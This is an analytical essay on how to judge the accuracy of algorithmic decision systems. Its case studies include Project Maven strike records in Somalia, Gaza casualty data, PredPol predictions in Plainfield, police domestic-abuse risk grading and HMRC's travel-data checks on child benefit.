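Casualty records are hard to use as evidence of a targeting system's accuracy, even though they seem to be the most direct test of it. Someone has to decide which of the dead were fighters, and the force that killed them often disagrees with their relatives. The number of civilians killed also depends on the rules for approving strikes, the weapons used and who is nearby. A low share of civilians among the dead, or a fall in civilian deaths per strike after an army adopts a system, therefore doesn't by itself show that the system is accurate.

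### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is a US military programme, approved in April 2017, that began by using computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In December 2017 it reached an airbase in Somalia, where US forces were fighting the Islamist insurgents of al-Shabaab. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years on either side of that date, using records from Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes. The Intercept and Airwars carried out the investigation jointly, and Airwars published it as *Maven's dawn*. The last row of this table is calculated from the first two.

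| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 7 percentage points. If strikes are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so chance could explain the increase.

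Shabibi acknowledges that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

The timing fits the new rules better than it fits Maven. Amnesty International counted 14 US strikes in 2016, according to the Mail & Guardian, and 34 between the declaration and the end of 2017, according to Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019). The later count works out to about 3.8 a month from April. In 2018, Maven's first full year, there were 47 strikes, or 3.9 a month. The pace jumped to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, but by then Maven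 had been in Somalia for over a year. Shabibi's "before" period combines about sixteen months under the old rules with eight under the new ones. Comparing only those eight months with 2018 would be fairer, but would leave fewer strikes to compare.

The records also changed. Airwars took them over from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019, during the "after" period, and a nine-month review then found much more locally reported civilian harm. The review also covered earlier years, but reports from 2016 may have been harder to find by then. The size of the rise in deaths also depends on the date used to divide the periods. Defense One (2019) describes an alleged drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017, the month Maven arrived. Witnesses said it killed five civilians. Moving a strike of that size from one period to the other would change the roughly threefold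 rise to 2.5-fold or 4.2-fold, depending on the direction.

Strikes carried out after Maven arrived were not necessarily carried out with its help. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book about the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson, which is also Shabibi's source for Maven's history. According to the book, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, but later got some use out of it with a contractor's help. Information on which strikes it contributed to remains classified. If it contributed to 30 of the 153 strikes and halved the share of those that harmed civilians, from 20% to 10%, three fewer strikes would have harmed civilians, too small a change to notice in the totals. An increase from 20% to 30% would be just as hard to notice.

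The US military may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official had said that Maven helped to identify that night's targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A spokesperson then told the investigators that nothing indicated any use of AI in the targeting, but also that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says that they do not examine what technology was used to choose the target.

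The Somalia figures are evidence against the expectation that Maven would make strikes there visibly safer, but they can't establish that Maven made the strikes more dangerous, or that it had any effect at all.

### Barisha: a correct detection and a disputed target

Maven reportedly did play a part in a strike on 26 October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who says they were driving him home from work, lost his right arm.

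The military said the van had shown hostile intent and the men were combatants who ignored warning shots. But the Pentagon's own confidential report placed the warning shots only seconds before the airstrike, according to NPR's *Pentagon reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid*, and US officials had not compiled intelligence to support calling the men combatants. The pilot thought the van exploded after the first hits, a possible sign that it carried weapons, and fired again as the men fled. The Pentagon could not confirm what caused the explosions, and NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found no record that the Pentagon had contacted Barakat. The Pentagon rejected his claim, later agreed to look at the case again, and never released the result.

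Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which people then judged to be a threat. In a casualty count, the strike would be a failure if the cousins were civilians and a success if they were fighters, but the detection was correct either way. Better detection can increase civilian deaths. If a commander wrongly judges one civilian vehicle in ten to be hostile, a detector that shows him twice as many civilian vehicles will double the number he attacks.

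### Recognition rates and the defenders' case

Most public figures for Maven's recognition accuracy are historical, and they vary with the setting. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10%. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people were harder to pick out against green jungle than against dusty ground. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

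Snow also caused trouble in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and the Americans gathered new images to retrain them, according to the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The early figures are therefore weak evidence of how the current models perform, but more recent public statements mostly concern speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the platform that grew out of Maven with helping to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

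These reports do not all measure the same thing. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, which is a false discovery rate, whereas the 60% and 84% figures look more like sensitivity.

Maven's defenders have a good point that a detector that recognises fewer objects than people do on the same images can still find much that they would miss. Analysts sometimes reviewed as little as 4% of the drone footage, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). If objects were spread evenly across the footage, analysts who recognised 84% of the objects in that 4% would have found about 3% of the total, while software that recognised 60% but processed all the footage would have found 60%. Analysts presumably chose the most important 4%, so the real gap was smaller. Kraus reports that during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding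 in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

A 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the programme. Another, who had witnessed a "friendly fire" attack in 2011, said that an algorithm would never have taken the shot. Anyone with the original footage could test such claims by running the software on it. Palantir, which builds the current platform, told Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Kraus accepts that AI can spot civilians whom people overlook but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because efficient targeting may encourage more strikes.

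### The 17% in an Israeli database

In Gaza, the Israeli army's own records suggest that most of the dead were civilians. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, describes a classified military intelligence database. It listed 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, 7,330 of them were listed as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Named fighters were therefore about 17% of the dead, or 14% counting only those listed as certainly dead.

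The army confirmed that the database exists, and its first reply did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase", and said that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not give other numbers or explain the change.

The 17% may be too low because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If it missed 5,000 such people, the share would be 26%. It may be too high because the Health Ministry's count probably omits many deaths. With 80,000 dead and the same 8,900 fighters, the share would be 11%. Israeli leaders have given much higher numbers of militants killed. In January 2025 the outgoing chief of staff claimed 20,000, which would be 38% of 53,000 deaths.

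These shares don't estimate Lavender's precision, because the death toll includes bystanders, whom no system had flagged, and people killed by ground troops or in strikes on targets chosen by other means. Suppose every strike kills its intended target and everyone else it kills is a civilian. If 90% of the targets are militants and each strike kills 4.4 other people on average, militants make up 17% of the dead. They also make up 17% if only half of the targets are militants and each strike kills two other people. A low share of militants among the dead is therefore compatible with both the 90% that Abraham's sources reported and a much less precise system.

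The list of names might be more useful than the count of deaths. The sources said it was based on the groups' internal documents, though the journalists could not verify this. If so, the army could compare the people Lavender flagged in 2023 with reference labels that were not influenced by the system's output or the officers who checked it. The size of the list also narrows the earlier guesses about how many militants Lavender missed. If there were 47,653 militants and 33,300 of the 37,000 flagged people were among them, Lavender's sensitivity was about 70%. However, the two lists date from different stages of the war, and membership may be defined differently in each.

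### When the attacking force assigns the label

The database was stricter than the army's earlier counts. An official security source told +972 Magazine that those counts had relied largely on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people are "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". In late 2024, the army's Southern Command estimated about 17,000 dead militants without a list of names. Even after months more of war, intelligence staff who required a name and supporting evidence counted about half as many.

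A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed. An unarmed person may still not be a civilian if the test is membership of an armed group, but being unarmed removes one obvious reason to label them a terrorist. Haaretz found that only 10 of 200 supposed terrorists killed in another area could be verified as Hamas operatives. Nobody had shown whether the other 190 were operatives or civilians.

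When so many cases are unresolved, the result can depend mostly on the rule for counting them. Suppose a force has good evidence that 30 of the 100 people it killed were fighters and five were civilians. Its strikes appear 95% correct if it counts the other 65 as fighters and 30% correct if it counts them as civilians.

The label can also repeat the judgment that led to the strike, much as Lavender's checkers may have shared the system's errors. Officers who review a man's death using the same mistaken file will conclude that they killed a militant. Testing the original decision requires evidence that did not influence it, such as a membership document captured later, a search of the wreckage or the testimony of people who knew him.

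Attacking forces sometimes correct their casualty records. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The correction lowered the recorded share of militants among the dead from 100% to 60%. Yet these were the only two civilian casualties Africa Command had acknowledged in more than a decade of attacks, according to The Intercept (2020). Africa Command's internal documents listed seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. In another case, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, concluded that its forces had killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, after mistaking him for an al-Qaeda target.

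### What independent casualty records add and miss

Independent monitors collect evidence that an attacking force may never seek, such as names and relatives' accounts, and their work can change the official record. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) describes a Defense Department report that acknowledged these killings in Yemen after Airwars had documented the bombing campaign strike by strike.

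Monitors can also leave a disputed label open. When local sources disagreed about whether a man killed near Haramka in Somalia in October 2022 was a militant, Airwars (2022) recorded between zero and one civilian deaths. The minimum figures in Shabibi's comparison are similarly cautious. Labels can conflict even in a case that the military has accepted. According to Airwars, most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him among the "martyrs" of two militia brigades.

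Local testimony can also be wrong. Africa Command says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) that al-Shabaab has coerced civilians into making false claims and has circulated old or doctored footage. This is a reason to check individual reports, but it doesn't justify treating all of them as false. Counts based on testimony can also be too low, because they omit unreported deaths.

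It can also be hard to tell who carried out a strike. In August 2024, as more foreign forces became active in Somalia, Airwars added a category for international forces it could not identify. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The minimum counts in Shabibi's four-year comparison add up to 104, which is more than the lower end of that range. The comparison covers "alleged" US strikes, so it may include some with weaker evidence of American responsibility. If the share of doubtful strikes changed between the two periods, the comparison would be biased, and the bias could not be detected from the totals.

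Fewer official figures are now available to compare with these counts. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command has disclosed at least that many strikes in 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Disclosing which strikes used Maven would also help less than it once might have, because there are few strikes without it for comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the platform supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

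## Crime prediction in Plainfield, New Jersey

The police in Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, paid for crime prediction software but hardly used it. Its predictions therefore had almost no effect on the crimes that followed, which makes the software easier to evaluate than a targeting system in a war. The company Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, supplied about 80 predictions a day based on the city's past crime reports. Each prediction gave a type of crime, a square about 500 feet across and a police shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes.

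The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of these predictions, from 25 February to 18 December 2018, with the crimes reported to the Plainfield police. Fewer than 100 matched. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one category, and 0.1% for burglary.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction as correct if the police had a report of the same type of crime inside the square during the shift. The journalists widened the squares to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which could only raise the software's measured accuracy. They excluded 129 predictions because officers had visited those squares at the predicted time and might have deterred a crime. Including them made no significant difference.

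Geolitica did not reply to The Markup, and it closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said the department had wanted to know where its officers should be, but had rarely used the software, "if at all", and got rid of it. A former Plainfield sergeant had praised the product on Geolitica's website, describing a robbery 10 feet from a predicted spot. Guarino didn't recognise the incident. It could easily have happened, since 32 of the 5,722 robbery and assault predictions came true in ten months, but one success is little evidence of the software's overall accuracy.

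### Comparison with chance and with past hot spots

Hardly any square has a robbery on a given shift, so even an excellent forecaster would usually be wrong. A success rate of 0.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that the software did badly. The useful comparison is with the success rate of a cheaper way of choosing squares.

The published figures allow a rough comparison with random choice. The software flagged about 360 different locations over 297 days. Suppose that all 139 reported robberies and assaults happened at those locations, spread evenly over places and hours. Each location would then have a 0.13% chance of one per day, and a 0.06% chance per shift. The same calculation works for burglary:

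| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Predictions that matched | 0.56% | About 0.1% |
| Matches expected by chance | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that fell inside a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Number expected by chance | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The robbery predictions matched nearly six times as many crimes as randomly chosen squares would have. The ratio in the upper rows is higher because some predictions overlapped, so 20 crimes produced 32 matches. The burglary predictions matched eight crimes, compared with about five expected by chance. Randomly chosen squares would match at least eight about 15% of the time.

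These estimates could be too high or too low. Crimes outside the 360 locations would lower the chance figures. The wider squares cover up to 44% more ground, which could raise the expected numbers to 5.0 and 7.4. The robbery predictions would still do four times better than chance, but the burglary predictions would be about level with it. Some of the advantage for robbery may also come from flagging the busiest hours, which police already know. The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than random guessing is fair for burglary but understates the results for robbery.

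A prediction can be better than chance and still not be useful. Officers would have had to visit about 179 squares for each one that had a matching robbery or assault. The average recorded visit lasted 20 minutes, about 3% of a shift, so an officer would be present during the crime on roughly one visit in 6,000. However, patrols are mostly meant to deter crime, and officers can do that without being there at the exact time a crime would have happened.

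A map of past hot spots is a stronger baseline than random choice. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. If robbery in Plainfield were as concentrated, the busiest 2.5% of places would contain at least 28% of it. Geolitica's robbery predictions covered about 2.5% of the 360 locations at any moment and caught 14% of robberies. The Seattle figure is based on blocks identified in hindsight and includes every type of crime, so a map drawn in advance would catch less than 28%, but it would need to catch only 14% to match the software.

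The software may in effect have been drawing such a map. The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J.*, a data sheet on the city's predictions, lists one census block with public housing that received predictions on 98% of days. In Elgin, Illinois, which also used Geolitica, the police chief wrote that many officers thought they made similar predictions from their own knowledge of local trends.

Anyone could run the comparison with The Markup's published data and code. They would rank the squares by robberies up to the end of July, flag the top squares on every later shift, using as many flags as the software did, and count the robberies caught. But only about 65 robberies and assaults would fall after July if they were evenly spread over the year, and the software would catch about nine of them, so a map that caught 12 would not be clearly better.

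### Reported crime as a stand-in for crime

Both the software and The Markup's test relied on crimes that the police knew about. In a 2019 government report, 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States said they had told the police. If that rate held in Plainfield and unreported robberies happened in the same places and at the same times as reported ones, the software's true success rate would be about 1.4% instead of 0.56%. The success rate for random squares would rise by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two would not change.

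If victims in some neighbourhoods reported crimes less often than victims in others, software trained on those reports would send too few patrols to the neighbourhoods that reported less, yet still score well when tested against the same reports. A 2012 federal report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and richer victims. Plainfield also recorded only the most serious offence in each incident. If a burglar killed a householder, the record would show only a murder, and a correct burglary prediction would be counted as wrong.

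Police activity distorts the records in another way. Residents report some crimes, while officers discover others on patrol. An officer can't discover a crime on a street that nobody patrols, so discovered crimes are a case of selective labels.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

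### How patrols can justify more patrols

Lum and Isaac next simulated what would happen if officers found more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. On each simulated day, the police recorded 20% more crime in the targeted squares than the original data contained, and the extra records went into the following days' forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted squares and other squares widened, although the simulation had changed only the officers' behaviour.

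*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to one officer and two areas. A visit to area A turns up a crime 10% of the time, and a visit to area B 11% of the time. Each day the officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there. If the records start out equal, B will on average supply 52.4% of the new ones (11 out of every 21). This raises B's share of visits above half, which raises its share of new records further. By the time B gets 60% of the visits, it supplies 62.3% of new records. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of visits, so the process settles only when B gets every patrol, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52.4%.

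If the areas had equal crime rates, the starting records and early luck would determine how visits were split between them, and no later evidence would correct the split. An area with 90% of the visits would produce 90% of the records, which would seem to confirm that it needed 90% of the visits.

The result for 10% and 11% holds only in the very long run. The records in the two areas grow like savings at 10% and 11% interest. By the time B had nine times as many records as A, A's records would have grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The loop runs much faster when the crime rates differ more and old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas over 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of dropping out each day. The simulation converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 57% of them.

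Crimes reported by residents slow the feedback loop because residents can report them whether or not an officer is there. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. This result assumes that residents in both areas report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the police discard discovered crimes more often in the places they visit more often. An area that gets 90% of the visits would lose 90% of its discovered records. In their simulations, this correction brought the forecasts close to the correct split.

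Records of offences that police find by looking, such as drug possession or carrying a weapon, are therefore the most exposed. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of offences discovered through stop and search. Burglary and car theft are less exposed because a victim usually finds the crime and decides whether to call the police. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said in its defence that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

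In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check, and that victims' reports also vary by neighbourhood. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) supports her with a simulation of Bogotá, in which models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crime. This kind of bias can arise without a feedback loop, and avoiding drug crimes would not remove it.

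Geolitica is very unlikely to have created a feedback loop in Plainfield, because officers ignored it, but older patrol habits may have shaped the records it used. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the city's crime reports don't show whether the public reported a crime or an officer discovered it. Dropping the software wouldn't necessarily help. In Semsar and colleagues' 300-day simulation of Baltimore, conventional hot-spot policing also produced feedback loops. The predictive method was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland.

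### Predictions that prevent crimes, and field trials

A correct prediction is counted as wrong if a patrol deters the predicted robbery. If Plainfield had sent officers to every flagged square and halved the number of robberies there, the success rate would have fallen from 0.56% to 0.28% because the predictions had helped police prevent robberies. Leaving out the patrolled squares avoids this problem, but the remaining data can't show whether patrols deter crime. No matching crime followed in the 44 squares flagged for robbery or assault and the 37 flagged for burglary that officers visited, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, since 81 unpatrolled squares would have produced only about 0.3 crimes at the usual success rates.

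Researchers can separate forecasting from deterrence by withholding predictions from officers. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test of the algorithm behind PredPol in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose twenty squares, 150 metres across, for each 12-hour shift. On days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. This is better evidence of forecasting skill than the Plainfield figures because it compares the algorithm with people who did the same task and chose the same number of squares.

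Mohler and colleagues also tested deterrence in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers patrolled from either the algorithm's map or the analysts' map, chosen at random, without knowing that the maps came from different sources. Patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, lists this as the reduction for each 1,000 minutes of patrol. The effect of the analysts' map was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

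Independent trials have been less favourable. The R Street Institute reports that a randomised evaluation by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In Philadelphia, marked police cars appeared to reduce property crime in predicted squares, but the result was not statistically significant. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, attribute this to the small size of the squares. Although the city had more property crime per person than Chicago or Los Angeles, so few crimes happened in a 500-foot square during one shift that the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. They simulated four alternative designs, and only one, which used larger areas, solved the problem.

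Based on the Plainfield figures, a trial would need about 8,400 patrolled squares and as many unpatrolled ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.56% to 0.28%. Collecting that many would take more than two years at the rate the software issued robbery predictions. Using larger areas would shorten the trial but expose more residents to extra policing based on a forecast.

### How well police officers predict

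Software that is usually wrong may still improve on officers' judgment. For choosing squares, the human baseline is the choices made by analysts in Los Angeles and Kent. For forecasts about people, the best evidence comes from domestic abuse cases in England, where officers' forecasts also affect what happens next.

In domestic abuse cases, Greater Manchester Police officers ask the victim 28 standard questions and then grade the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Victims graded as high-risk get protective services. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) describes a series of studies that compare these grades with whether the police received another call within 12 months about serious violence or a sexual offence. Of 16,203 cases reported by the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics, 1,917 were followed by a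 repeat attack, and officers had not graded 1,702 of these as high-risk, which gives a sensitivity of 11%.

In *Comparing conventional and machine-learning approaches to risk assessment in domestic abuse cases*, Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier (2020) found officers less accurate than a rule that used only the base rate, so the officers failed Meehl and Rosen's test. The officers' AUROC was 0.515, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. If this comes from the single cut-off between high risk and the rest, as the paper's description suggests, the officers also graded about 8% of the cases with no repeat attack as high-risk. About 15% of their high-risk cases would then have led to another attack, compared with 12% of all cases.

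These figures could understate the officers' accuracy. If a high-risk grade brings help that prevents an attack, a correct forecast is counted as a false alarm. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, adjust for this with a method described in Grogger's earlier slides. They first use a causal forest, a machine-learning technique, to estimate how much police action changed the chance of another attack in each type of case. They then combine that estimate with what the police did and what happened afterwards to infer what would have happened without police action. As expected, the adjusted data contain more correct warnings and fewer false alarms, but the officers still predicted poorly, and some did worse than chance.

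The adjustment assumes that the records capture everything that influenced both the officers' actions and the later violence. This is a strong assumption, since an officer may notice fear that no form records. It is less worrying because *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk assessments had no discernible effect on repeat violence. The paper's best estimate was a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, or about ten prevented attacks across the roughly 1,400 cases that officers would have graded as high-risk. Counting these would raise the officers' sensitivity only from 11.2% to 11.7%.

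Officers gave too much weight to visible injuries and threats to kill, and too little to the abuser's drinking or drug use, which was common and did predict further attacks. They also had little training in risk assessment and seldom learned how their cases turned out. A statistical model using police records did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.64, and missed as few as 24% of repeat attacks, while officers missed 89%. But the model caught more attacks partly because it flagged more cases. If the 0.64 and the 24% came from the same version of the model and a single cut-off, it would have flagged about 48% of the cases with no repeat attack, six times the officers' rate, and protective services would have had to cover more than half of all cases.

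## British benefit checks that did worse in use than in the pilot

Two British checks on benefit claims did well in their pilots but were right much less often in general use. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran one to find parents who had emigrated and were still claiming child benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions ran the other to find people receiving the wrong amount of housing benefit.

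HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and a parent can go from a child's birth to its sixteenth birthday without having to confirm anything. Most parents who move abroad lose their entitlement, but HMRC often doesn't hear that they have gone. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find them by sending claimants' details to the Home Office. The Home Office compared the details with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks.

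This check used data matching rather than a model trained on past cases, and HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend or end a claim. An evaluator can still score the matching like any other classifier, because it put people into a category.

### The pilot and the first rollout

For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped another 527. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of those who could not or did not reply.

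The first rollout began in August 2025. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries without checking the payroll records first, then stopped opening new ones at the end of October and ran a simpler payroll check on the families it had already suspended. The National Audit Office compared the two stages on the same basis, using results up to April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
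| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The travel data were therefore wrong in 46% of the pilot's cases. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 39% of cases in the first rollout were ineligible as of late July, when only about 100 enquiries were still open.

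HMRC's own figure for the pilot is 61%, because HMRC counts only the 3,656 enquiries it opened. Without the payroll check, the pilot's figure would have been 54%, so dropping that check explains 7 or 8 points of the fall from 61% to 39%. The other 14 or 15 points need a different explanation, and chance is unlikely to be it, because the margin of error on the pilot's figure is less than two points.

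### What changed, and what had been wrong all along

HMRC removed the payroll check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Moving the check to the end of the process did not change how many parents had emigrated, so the base rate stayed the same. The false positive rate rose because families the check would have cleared now lost their payments until they proved their case.

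Even in the pilot, the check cleared only 27% of the eligible families whom the travel data had flagged, since it can't help people who are self-employed or out of work. If HMRC had run the simpler version of the check first in 2025, 5,327 families would have kept their payments, but about 9,100 other eligible families would still have lost theirs for a time. The check may also have wrongly cleared some parents, such as those working abroad for a British employer. HMRC did not investigate the people the check cleared, so nobody knows how many had left the UK.

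Unused flight bookings caused false matches in both stages. Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who missed or cancelled their flights. The Detail, a Belfast news site that investigated the scheme with The Guardian, reported in *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* that one woman lost her benefit over a flight she had missed while in intensive care. Unused bookings raise the false positive rate without affecting the base rate.

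A change HMRC had not planned probably made these records more harmful. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout the Home Office looked back five years, so some families had to explain an absence from before their child was born. If one eligible family in 500 leaves a misleading record each year, about one in 100 will have done so over five years. The longer period also brings in more people who really had been away, so it may have raised the base rate as well as the false positive rate.

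HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot. This is odd because a period five times as long should produce more matches of both kinds.

HMRC says the success rate was lower because it relaxed the standard of proof. After complaints in October 2025, it let suspended claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. This changes the reference label but not the base rate or the match. A parent who would have counted as ineligible in the pilot for lack of documents could now count as eligible. This explanation would also fit the steady match rate, because relaxing the standard changes the verdicts on matches but not the number of matches.

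At the pilot's rate of 54%, the first rollout would have found about 12,700 ineligible claimants, 3,400 more than it did. For claimants wrongly cleared by telephone to explain the whole shortfall, more than a third of the roughly 9,100 families that HMRC cleared by means other than the payroll check would have had to be ineligible. The simpler payroll check, which the National Audit Office describes as less robust than the original, may have missed some of the 3,400. Even so, the longer period probably accounts for part of the drop.

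| Cause | In the pilot? | Effect on the base rate | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payroll check at the start | No | None | More false positives |
| Bookings never flown | Yes | None | False positives in both stages |
| Returns through Dublin | Yes | None | False positives, mostly in Northern Ireland |
| Five years of records instead of one | No | May have raised it | Probably more false positives |
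| Proof by telephone | No | Lowers the measured rate only | More flags counted as wrong |

None of these causes is label shift, so the prior-odds correction could not have predicted the rollout's results from the pilot's.

### Returns through Dublin

People in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and cross an open land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. In the pilot, the travel data flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland as having left, but only 28 had, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. In the first rollout, HMRC sent enquiries to 826 families in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, so 90% of the flags were wrong.

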